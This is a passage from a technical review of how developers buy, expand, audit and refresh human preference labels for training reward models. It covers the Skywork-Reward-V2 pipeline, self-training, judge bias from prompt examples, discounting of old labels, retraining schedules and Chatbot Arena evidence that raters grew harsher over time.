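Preference drift can create more errors of this kind. If every model learned from text written before people changed their minds, they will all confidently give the outdated answer.

### Checking some confident labels at random

Random checks of confident labels uncover such errors and also help a developer measure how accurate the labels are overall. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) lets a developer concentrate human labels where the model is uncertain, then accounts for the uneven sampling by dividing each correction by the probability of checking that item. If a confident label had a 1 percent chance of being checked and turns out to be wrong, its correction is multiplied by 100, so a single error of this kind can change the overall estimate substantially.

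In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) therefore blend uncertainty sampling with random sampling. Their program estimates which blend would give the most precise result. With enough data and good error estimates, that blend is at least as precise as either method alone. They tested it on a survey about a presidential candidate, using a deliberately undertrained model to predict the answers. Choosing people by the model's uncertainty gave a less precise estimate than choosing at random, and the blend was more precise than either. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best blend typically gave random sampling three-quarters of the weight.

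A simpler design sorts the AI's answers into bands by confidence and checks a random sample from each. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, provided each band is weighted by its size. They used it to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 200 checked answers. The typical error was 2.5 percentage points when larger bands received more checks and 4.6 points when every band received the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helped slightly in the first case and made the estimate worse in the second.

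To improve training labels, a developer should still spend most of the money on suspect comparisons, but could reserve some for a random sample of the confident ones. A sample of 300 would cost $390. The results would be harder to interpret than those for multiple-choice questions, because people disagree about preferences. If two people agree on 80 percent of comparisons, and every comparison is equally contentious, even a judge that always matched the majority would differ from about 11 percent of individual verdicts. A disagreement rate of 20 percent in the sample would be well above that, since the standard error is about two points. In that case, the developer should check whether the disagreements concern a particular topic or type of answer, and send more of those comparisons to people however confident the models are.

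## Experiments that expand an existing set of human labels

Targeted labelling replaces some AI labels with human ones, whereas synthetic expansion uses human labels to guide the labelling of pairs that no person will read. In the largest published attempt, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million for training. More than 99 percent of the pairs contained AI-written prompts or responses, and AI had also produced most of the original labels.

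### How the Skywork pipeline works

The team started with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, language models wrote a brief that classified the task, estimated how objective and controversial the choice was, listed the qualities a user would want, and gave a guideline for judging the pair. Annotators corrected the brief and picked the better response. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult AI assistants, but they made the final decision. The team calls these human-verified labels "gold" and the labels from LLM judges "silver".

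In each of the eight rounds that followed, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. A program then searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones similar to the gold pairs. It retrieved up to eight for each gold pair the reward model got wrong, and fewer for each one it got right. For example, it retrieved up to four if the reward model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one if the probability was 0.9. LLM judges labelled the new pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples, while people added more gold labels.

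The eight rounds covered about a million pairs. The team filtered the remaining pairs automatically by checking their existing labels against its reward models. To save money, it used LLM judges only on pairs where the best reward model's preference differed from the existing label.

The resulting reward model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. One of the benchmarks consists of real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The new model agreed with those voters 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the older one. The new model also roughly matched the much larger LLM judges, which averaged 86.0 when voting together.

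### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues tested most parts of their pipeline in the first round only, because rerunning all of it without each part in turn would have taken too long. Having LLM judges filter the new pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding similar human-labelled examples to the judges' prompts raised it by another 0.9 points. Human curation raised the score the most, by 2.3 points over the seed model.

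The gain from human labels depended heavily on how the annotators worked. In a second first-round test, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. Their labels improved the seed model by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had the AI-written brief, and by 3.2 points when they followed the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. Reward models trained on the three sets before relabelling had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the choice of pairs could explain the 0.4-point gain, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

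AI did a good deal of the work behind these "human" labels, with language models assisting annotators and checking many of the objective questions in advance. When the team relabelled the gold pairs by other methods, people without AI tools matched the gold labels on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. LLM judges alone matched 75 and 63 percent, and judges with human curation and retrieved examples matched 93 and 84 percent. The gold labels came from the guided protocol, so this comparison favours methods that resemble it.

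One comparison covered all eight rounds, but not the automatic filtering that followed. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the pairs collected up to each round. "Flips" are rejected pairs that the team returned to the training data with the winner and loser swapped.

| Round | No filtering | LLM judges and reward model only | The same, with flips | Human-guided | Human-guided, with flips |
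|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The score rose by about three points over eight rounds without human guidance, compared with eight points with guidance and ten with both guidance and flips. The unguided version still used pairs selected during the human-guided run, so a pipeline with no human involvement might have done worse.

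### Paying for better labels or for repairs

Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the seed model in an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 percent of that version, was enough to beat the previous best open reward model. Those curated pairs had already been through the pipeline, so a developer would have to pay for the gold labels and the filtering before training on them.

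Liu and colleagues employed fewer than 20 annotators for about nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. The team estimates that each label cost $0.10 to $0.70, so the total cost was probably between $8,000 and $82,000, excluding the unpaid time of authors who helped. A label could take from ten seconds to five minutes. At $0.70 for five minutes, an annotator would earn $8.40 an hour, so many developers would have to pay more.

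If a label made under the full protocol costs three times as much as a raw one, a developer could buy three times as many raw labels for the same money. Those would add about 1.2 points if the benefit grew in proportion to their number, compared with 3.2 points for the full-protocol labels. This estimate is rough because the 0.4-point gain measured for raw labels is so uncertain, but it suggests that a developer should try better instructions and tools before ordering a larger batch.

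Repairing old labels can be cheaper still. The filter had rejected 14 million pairs, and adding flipped pairs from this group raised the final model's average from 85.8 to 88.6 without any further labelling. People who checked a sample agreed with 92 percent of the flips and 86 percent of the labels the filter had kept. When the team used two older Skywork reward models as the filter instead, people agreed with only about 60 percent of the flips. The table also shows that repair depends on human guidance, since flipping lowered the score in most rounds when no human labels guided the process. A developer who wants to repair a large dataset should therefore first buy enough careful labels to train the filter.

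Liu and colleagues give an example budget of $50,000, with gold labels at $0.50, silver labels at $0.05 and automatic filtering at $0.01 a pair. They suggest spending $25,000 on 50,000 gold labels and the rest on 500,000 silver labels and several million filtered pairs. But the silver labels alone would use up the second $25,000, leaving nothing for the filtered pairs. The budget could cover 50,000 gold labels, 300,000 silver labels and a million filtered pairs. The team projects from its scaling results that a set of more than a million pairs would match the earlier 70-billion-parameter model, but it hasn't tested this with a new dataset.

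The results may not carry over to matters of taste. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. They also followed written guidelines instead of their own preferences, which the team acknowledges may leave out minority views. About three-quarters of the pairs were objective, mostly requests for information or code, where search engines and AI tools help most. The benchmarks also measure correctness more than popularity. Of the public datasets that the team tested separately, 100,000 raw Chatbot Arena votes best predicted other Arena votes, at 69 percent, but had one of the lower averages across all benchmarks.

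### Growing a small set of human labels

A developer without Skywork's resources can train a reward model on a small set of human labels and then use it to label more pairs. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), the reward model starts with 15 percent of a dataset's labels.

It then estimates the probability that each unlabelled response is good, and keeps a pair if one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. After retraining on these pairs, it labels the rest again. Once the easy pairs stop helping, it moves on to pairs whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.3, even if both responses look good or both look bad.

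The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B reward models on test pairs.

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| TL;DR | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across three models and all four datasets, self-training raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points, leaving it 0.3 points below the accuracy from training on all the labels. The first loop helped most. The second helped least and sometimes did harm, because it added more pairs like those the model could already judge. On Stack Overflow, the Llama 3 8B model did as well with 15 percent of the labels as with all of them, but the full set improved the other two models by 1.6 and 3.6 points. A developer can cheaply check whether more labels still help by training on half of the existing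 labels and then on all of them.

Self-training may add less than the improvement over the seed model suggests. The seed model's accuracy of 57 percent is little better than guessing, and a much smaller model in a later experiment reached 64 percent on Anthropic's data with 30 percent of the labels. Some of the gain may come from extra training that the seed model lacked. Any real gain must come from general knowledge that the language model already had.

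That later experiment comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. A model with 125 million or 500 million parameters learns from 20 to 30 percent of the human labels, then labels the remaining pairs. A larger model trains on those labels with DPO, giving each pair a weight of

2 × (probability of the chosen response − 0.5)

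A pair to which the small model assigns a probability of 0.5 has a weight of 0. A pair with a probability of 0.73 has a weight of 0.46, and one with 0.95 has a weight of 0.9.

With 20 percent of the human labels, this method scored 70.3 percent, while ordinary DPO scored 69.7 percent with all of them. With 30 percent, it scored higher than ordinary DPO by an average of 5.5 points for a Qwen model and 2.4 for a smaller OPT model, although the OPT model did two points worse on the combined Anthropic data. Each score is the share of prompts on which a reward model rated the trained model's answer higher than the same model's answer before DPO. Afzali and colleagues had first trained each model to imitate the responses its own labeller chose, so the starting models differed, and a worse one had more room to improve. The results come from single runs, with no human evaluation.

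Even if the advantage is real, it doesn't mean the small model's labels are better than people's. The small model agreed with the human labels on only 63 to 69 percent of pairs. The weighting may help mainly by ignoring ambiguous pairs, and a developer could weight human-labelled pairs the same way. The weighting also gives the small model's most confident errors the most influence.

More seed labels still help when a developer uses expansion. Lee, Lim and colleagues' semi-supervised method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7 percent with 1 percent of UltraFeedback's 61,135 labels, 30.0 percent with 10 percent of them, and 32.4 percent with all of them. Each tenfold increase added two or three points, although these seed labels came from AI.

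Expansion has also worked with only a few labels per person. In the *PerSPL* experiments, Xu and colleagues used 25 labelled comparisons from each Chatbot Arena user in the training group and 12 from each new user. Their method labels a shared pool of responses separately for each user and discards the uncertain cases. It predicted the choices of training users with 83 percent accuracy and those of new users with 81 percent. The best rival method, which used the same labels but not the pool, reached 81 and 78 percent. A Skywork reward model with no information about individual users reached 80 and 77 percent, so most of the accuracy came from preferences that people share.

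### Unbalanced examples can skew a judge

Expanding a set of human labels can copy their faults. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that an AI labeller's errors tend to lean in one direction. Mixing AI labels with human ones as if they were equally reliable therefore pulls the trained model towards the AI labeller's preferences.

The examples in a judge's prompt can create such a bias. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) asked a Llama judge to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the four worked examples in the prompt. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

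| Examples in the prompt | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected | 55.0–55.5% | 61.5–66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 percentage points higher than people's on one dataset and 19.5 points higher on the other. On the first dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected seven. Using mostly rejected examples had no comparable effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards accepting answers, so the accepted examples reinforced that bias while the rejected ones only offset it.

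The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, because only one set of examples was skewed in each direction. The set with mostly accepted examples also contained a different mix of question types. In a separate test with a single example in the prompt, acceptance rates were five to seven points higher when that example was accepted than when it was rejected, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

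The team recommends balancing the examples, correcting the judge's underlying tendency to accept answers, and averaging results over several sets of examples. In tests with a single example, changing that example moved measured accuracy by up to 18 points. Balancing the examples removes the inflated acceptance rate, but the judge still agreed only modestly with people about individual answers, so a developer would still need human checks.

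Nobody has shown that the same happens when a judge compares two responses. The closest equivalents would be examples in which the first response usually wins, or the longer one does. Liu and colleagues randomised the order of the responses, which guards against the position problem. Retrieving similar pairs could make the length problem worse, because similar pairs may all have the same kind of winner. A developer can test for this by having the judge compare a few hundred pairs twice, once with examples where short answers win and once with examples where long ones do. If many verdicts change, the judge is copying the style of the examples.

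### When the new data looks different

A reward model trained on expanded labels can look successful because its developer tests it on data much like the seeds. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using a small "teacher" model, a larger "student", and six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The teacher learned from half of a dataset's original labels and then labelled the other half. The student trained only on the teacher's labels. The team tested both models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in its group.

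Students often beat their teachers on the dataset they were trained on, but the advantage didn't always carry over to other datasets. One Llama student, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data with a method that encourages confident predictions, beat its teacher by 3.3 points on that dataset and by 3.1 on a second, but did 0.3 points worse on a third. Another Llama student, trained in the standard way on UltraFeedback, gained 1.7 points there and 5.8 on HelpSteer3, but only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A developer who tested only on the original dataset would have missed these differences.

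Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset distorts general knowledge the student already had. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original student and penalises the new one when its internal representations of responses differ too much from the copy's. It added about 14 percent to training time in one typical run. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 labels, it raised the student's advantage over its teacher from 1.7 to 3.6 points on HelpSteer3, from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's data, and from 4.8 to 7.9 on UltraFeedback. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But a Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data.

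The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, annotators and instructions, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failures. It resembles a shift in a developer's responses combined with a change of annotators, and it doesn't directly test whether people change their minds over time.

The team also compared the students with equally large models trained on original labels. On unfamiliar datasets, students trained in the standard way scored an average of 6.4 points lower than these models. Only about 1.2 of those points came from using the teacher's labels. The rest came from the mismatch between datasets and would have remained even if the student had learned from the original labels. For a developer whose prompts or responses have changed, replacing the synthetic labels on old pairs with human ones would therefore fix only a small part of the problem, and new human labels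 would be better used on the new pairs first.

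## Models and simulations of changing preferences

Preference drift makes old labels less valuable. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to measure how much value data loses as it ages. It defines an old dataset's equivalent size as the amount of current data that would train an equally accurate model. If 40 million words of old text train a model as well as 30 million words of current text, the old dataset's equivalent size is 30 million words.

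Even unlimited old data can have a small equivalent size. As the old dataset grows, the model learns the past more and more exactly, and its average loss on current data approaches

H(P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ Pₜ)

where P₀ describes current data and Pₜ describes data from t years ago. The first term is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the past differs from the present, and more old data doesn't reduce it. The earlier budget model has the same kind of limit, since even an unlimited set with a five-point bias is worth only 100 human labels.

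Adding old data to new can be worse than throwing the old data away. Suppose a developer has 500 current labels and 1,000 old ones, and the true win rate changed by ten points between the two collections. The old labels shift the average of all 1,500 by 6.7 points, which makes it only as accurate as the average of 54 current labels. Valavi and colleagues propose an algorithm that removes the oldest data step by step, as long as the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in size.

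They acknowledge that giving old data a low weight is better than deleting it. Under the earlier budget model, the old labels' average should get a weight of about 5 percent here, which makes the whole set worth 524 current labels. But the best weight depends on the amount of data. With a tenth as many labels of each kind, it would be about 29 percent, so a developer who tuned the weight on a small sample would give the old labels too much weight in the full set.

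Valavi and colleagues measured how fast real data ages by training small versions of the language model GPT-2 on Reddit posts and comments from different periods between 2006 and 2018. They tested each model on text from the other periods, then calculated how much training text from the test period would have given the same result. After about seven years, 100 MB of text was as useful for training as 50 MB of current text.

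*Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2021) estimated that text about world news loses half its value in 3 years, politics in 4.6, technology in 13, and history in more than 100. The loss wasn't always steady. Politics text from October 2012 lost most of its value during 2015, as the next presidential election approached.

Both studies measured how well models predict the next word, not preferences. A new phone's name makes a model trained on old text worse at predicting words, but it doesn't change what people want from a phone review. Advice about handshakes went out of date within weeks in 2020, although the language hardly changed. The seven-year figure therefore can't be used to estimate how fast preference labels age. The differences between topics are still a good reason to check labels about news more often than labels about history.

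### Discounting old labels

Son and colleagues adapted DPO to data in which preferences change. Their method, non-stationary DPO, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but lets the score of each response change over time. To learn the current scores, it multiplies each label's training loss by γ^age, where γ is between 0 and 1 and the newest labels have an age of 0. Age is counted in steps, and the developer decides whether a step is a day, a week or a month. With γ = 0.95, a label about 13.5 steps old counts half as much as a new one, and a label 45 steps old counts a tenth as much.

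Discounting old labels reduces precision. With γ = 0.95 and the same number of labels at every step, a simple discounted average is never more precise than an equally weighted average of 39 steps' labels, however long the history. With a lower γ, the average follows changes faster but effectively uses less data, so it is noisier. Son and colleagues call the error from limited data "learning" error and the error from drift "tracking" error.

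They prove a limit on the combined effect of the two, assuming that preferences move by no more than a total distance B. If θₜ is a list of d numbers that describes people's preferences at step t, this means

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_{T−1}‖ ≤ B

Preferences can move gradually or all at once, as long as the total stays within B. If the developer sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)) and has n labels, the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

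constant × d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times in standard results for fixed preferences. The proof also caps the number of labels per step, so the extra labels must come from a longer period. If preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, B grows with the period, and collecting labels for longer doesn't lower the bound. The proof applies to a simplified class of models and requires knowing B, which a real developer wouldn't.

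The first simulation had 100 steps with 20 labels each. Preferences stayed fixed for 33 steps, changed gradually over the next 33, and then settled. The formula would set γ to about 0.94, but any value from 0.5 to 0.97 gave accuracy above 80 percent. Son and colleagues also tried a sliding window, which uses only the most recent labels. A window of 33 steps, about as long as the final stable period, eventually did as well as discounting. A ten-step window learned more slowly, and windows long enough to include labels from the period of change were less accurate. Discounting is therefore safer for a developer who doesn't know when preferences changed.

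The team then trained Llama 2 7B on three larger simulations. One used survey answers from different countries to simulate American opinion gradually changing into German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. The other two used AI reward models as judges. The table shows how much more accurately the discounted model predicted current preferences.

| Simulated change | Gain over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
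| Opinions move gradually from one country's to another's | Up to nearly 10 points |
| Judges move gradually from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | More than 10 points |
| One judge suddenly replaces another near the end, reversing most labels | Up to 20 points |
| The same kind of switch on UltraFeedback, reversing 70 percent of labels or fewer | Little or none |
| No change | None |

Discounting did no harm when preferences stayed the same. Adding each label's date to the prompt, as an alternative to discounting, made no meaningful difference.

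Suppose that every preference reverses after step 80 of 100. Only 20 percent of the labels are current, so ordinary DPO learns the old preferences. With γ = 0.95, the current labels carry 65 percent of the weight, and the model learns the new preferences. This works only because the developer kept collecting labels after the change. If the reversal came five steps before the end, the current labels would carry 23 percent of the weight. They outweigh the old labels only about 14 steps after the reversal.

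If the developer stopped collecting labels before preferences changed, discounting older labels can't help. All the weights shrink by the same factor as the labels age, so the model learns the same preferences as before, and the developer can only fix this by buying new labels.

Son and colleagues constructed all the drift in these simulations. In the survey data, they kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. For one set of sudden changes, they chose γ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't normally know. The results show that discounting can help after a large change, but the real rate of drift remains unknown. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that models of some real participants' moral choices became less accurate over time, but it didn't measure how quickly preferences between chatbot answers change.

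A label's age is also a crude guide to whether it is out of date. Someone who has gone off horror films may like comedies as much as ever, but discounting older labels weakens both preferences equally. *WASP* (2026) includes a test in which new film ratings reverse some of a simulated user's preferences, confirm others, and leave the rest unmentioned. The model has to keep applying the unmentioned preferences.

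### When the bias grows with age

The earlier budget model treated the bias of synthetic labels as fixed. If preferences drift, the bias grows for as long as the AI labeller goes without new human judgements. Suppose the bias b starts at 0.01, or one percentage point, and rises by 0.005 a month. These rates are only illustrative. After a months, even an unlimited synthetic set is worth no more than

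0.25 / (0.01 + 0.005a)²

human labels. The table shows how this cap falls, along with the value of two smaller sets.

| Months since the labeller was up to date | Bias | Value of 100 synthetic labels | Value of 10,000 | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 96 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 2 points | 86 | 588 | 625 |
| 4 | 3 points | 74 | 270 | 278 |
| 8 | 5 points | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 12 | 7 points | 34 | 51 | 51 |

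Larger sets lose value faster. After eight months, the set of 100 has lost about half its value and the set of 10,000 has lost 95 percent. The small set loses less because most of its error is noise, which doesn't grow with age. Valavi and colleagues prove a similar result for equivalent size, showing that larger datasets lose a greater share of their value over time.

New synthetic labels from the same outdated labeller would have the same bias. With $1,000 to spend at the earlier prices, the best mix of human and synthetic labels is worth about 2,850 human labels at the start, 1,000 after four months and 850 after eight. The share of the budget that should go to human labels rises from 74 to 97 percent in the first four months.

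The developer can decide how often to update the labeller by weighing the cost of updates against the cost of errors. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) uses the schedule that minimises the cost of retraining plus the cost of the errors that an ageing model makes. Suppose an update costs $2,600, the price of 2,000 human labels, and brings the bias back to one point. Suppose also that the synthetic set is so large that only its bias matters, and that the developer would pay $520 a month to reduce the squared error by 0.0001. The cheapest schedule is then an update about every ten weeks. The best interval would rise to about three and a half months if preferences drifted half as fast, or to about four months if an update instead cost four times as much.

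Regol and colleagues also prove that over T periods, the best schedule includes at most

T − √(α/L)

retrainings. Here L is the most that one more period of newer data can change the model's error rate, and α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one period. Suppose one more month of data changes the error rate by at most one point, and retraining costs 1.3 times as much as a month of nothing but errors. Over a year, the bound is 0.6, so the developer shouldn't retrain at all. In practice, the developer has to forecast how fast the model will deteriorate. Regol and colleagues' forecasting method did better than existing ones on seven classification datasets, but they didn't test it on preferences.

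### Refreshing on a schedule or after an alarm

A developer could also wait for evidence that preferences have changed before paying for an update. *DARLING* (2026), which reviews methods for learning in changing environments, contrasts scheduled restarts with restarts triggered by a statistical test. Setting a good schedule requires an estimate of how much change to expect, but some tests work without one.

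*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches using simple classifiers and a fixed number of retrainings. In the main simulation, the correct way to classify examples changed halfway through a stream of 10,000 examples. The table shows accuracy after the change for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| When the model retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
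|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors passed a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test detected a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best after a single change, whether sudden or gradual. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed. The statistical test used only 30 percent of its retrainings during gradual change, because errors didn't rise sharply enough to trigger it. These alarms did somewhat better than the schedule when the correct answers kept switching back and forth, but that difference could be chance. The schedule also did best on real data about network attacks and loan defaults.

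Alarms would probably do worse with preferences. In Dasari's experiments, the right answer arrived free after every prediction, so checking for errors cost nothing. A developer who wants to know whether people's preferences have changed has to pay for human labels. An 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in a win rate between two months would require about 1,570 labels in each month, at a cost of about $2,040 a month, which is most of the price of the update in the example above. It therefore makes sense to buy a steady supply of labels that can be used both for training and to check for drift.

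A cheaper alarm monitors the prompts and responses and needs no labels. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), models retrained when the inputs changed were nearly as accurate on financial and web-traffic data as models retrained daily, and they needed far fewer retrainings. On heart recordings, the alarm could react too weakly or too late, because the link between recordings and diagnoses changed more visibly than the recordings did. Such an alarm can therefore detect response shift but not preference drift.

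Whichever approach the developer chooses, each update has to be ready before the next one is due. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps but took 520, so the system skipped every other update. Similarly, if labelling and training take five weeks, a monthly schedule could turn into an update every two months.

The timing of full retraining hardly mattered when the model learned a little from every new example. Every approach, including never retraining in full, was about 77 percent accurate in the main simulation. A chatbot that learns continuously from its users' choices might benefit similarly, though those choices are noisier than Dasari's labels.

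Even a model that learns continuously lags behind changing preferences, because it gets feedback only after the user has seen a response. *PREFER* (2026) simulated a reader whose interest gradually shifted from one aspect of product reviews to another. A version that chose review excerpts partly at random adapted better than a less random one, which tended to keep showing what the reader used to like. In *PEARL* (2026), three-quarters of simulated users reversed their preferences over three rounds, and every method did worse during the change. In round four, the new method, which kept trying different options, overtook one that always chose the apparent best option, and it finished 3.6 points ahead. A company that shows users only the kind of answer they preferred last year may therefore be slow to learn that they now want another kind.

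### Reward models that adapt from a few examples

Like an LLM judge, some reward models can adapt to new preferences without retraining if the developer puts a few fresh human comparisons in the prompt. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained such a model with one to 16 examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent with more examples.

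The training method keeps the model from becoming too confident when it has seen few examples. In one setting, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives the preferred response a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) after N examples, which is 67 percent with one example and 94 percent with 16. Hong and colleagues also reversed some of the examples about moral dilemmas and checked whether the model's preferences shifted in proportion. The shifts were more accurate than those of an LLM judge that wrote out its verdicts. This test resembles a population in which some people have changed their minds, although the team reversed the labels artificially.

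*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) argues that choices alone aren't enough for this kind of adaptation. It proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can make wrong predictions about a new kind of person even after seeing unlimited examples of that person's choices. A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and the simplified model can't always infer the strength from many choices. However, the proof applies only to that model. Under the paper's assumptions, the choices do contain the missing information, because fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to enough of them would recover the right scores.

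Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the theory they use, the difference between the scores of two options is

average choice / (2 × average response time)

where each choice counts as +1 or −1. In a simulation with unfamiliar preferences, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69 to 88 percent. Its accuracy on familiar preferences fell slightly, from 93 to 91 percent.

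Sun and colleagues also tested the method on real choices that 42 people had made between pairs of foods. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy for people not in the training data.

| Examples in the prompt | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The test involved new people, so it doesn't show whether the model could follow the same people as their tastes changed. Response times would also be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, because long answers take longer to read whether or not the choice is difficult.

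Sixteen human labels cost about $21, so a developer could replace the examples in the prompt every week. But a win rate measured from sixteen labels has a standard error of about 12 points, and a few unusual annotators could push the model in the wrong direction. The developer should test the adapted model on a larger, separate batch of recent labels before adopting new examples.

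## Evidence of change in real human judgements

Simulations can't show whether real people change how they judge AI answers, and such changes are hard to observe because the answers usually change too. Chatbot Arena unintentionally came close to the right experiment, because it kept many older models on the site and visitors went on judging them without knowing which models they were. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 of these blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models with fixed versions. A visitor wrote a prompt, read two answers, and voted for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad".

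### The same models, judged more harshly

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share was 17.1 percent. In fourteen pairs with at least 50 votes in both periods, the share rose from 15.5 percent in May to October 2023 to 23.3 percent in February to August 2024, with an increase in every pair.

The same visitors became harsher over this period, so the change in the site's audience can't be the only cause, though later visitors might also have been harder to please.

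| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 points |
| Votes by the same visitor in different months | 1.90 points |
| Votes by the same visitor on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 points |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 points |

The 2.30 figure comes from only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. Chen and colleagues also identified visitors by network address, so several people in an office or household could be counted as one.

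Newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had already developed higher standards from using AI elsewhere. These standards seem to change slowly, since seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make a visitor's next vote harsher. Models improved roughly as fast as standards rose. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6 percent) as at the start (19.4 percent).

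Controlling for language, difficulty and conversation length reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points on easy English prompts. This suggests that harder prompts do not fully explain the rise, but the controls depend on rough tags because the public data contain no prompt text.

A company might also have changed the settings of a supposedly fixed model. Chen and colleagues checked 40 models for this by tracking answer length, and only eight passed their stability test. Between pairs of those eight, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third smaller than the main estimate. Changes in how companies ran their models may therefore explain part of the trend, although the eight models also cover different periods. Changes to the website don't explain the trend, because the rise within periods between site updates was still 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending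 on how many updates the team counted.

### Old comparisons may outlast old ratings

When visitors picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about 66.5 percent of the time. The estimated trend in this share from January to August was 0.00 points a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval of at most 1.9 points in either direction over the seven months. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same period.

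Under the earlier budget model, the 14-point error would make even an unlimited number of January verdicts worth only about seven new ones for estimating how often people would reject both answers in August. For estimating the stronger model's share, an unlimited number of old comparisons would be worth about 620 new ones if the share had moved by the full 1.9 points, and more if it had moved less. Old pairwise labels may therefore stay useful for longer than old thumbs-up ratings.

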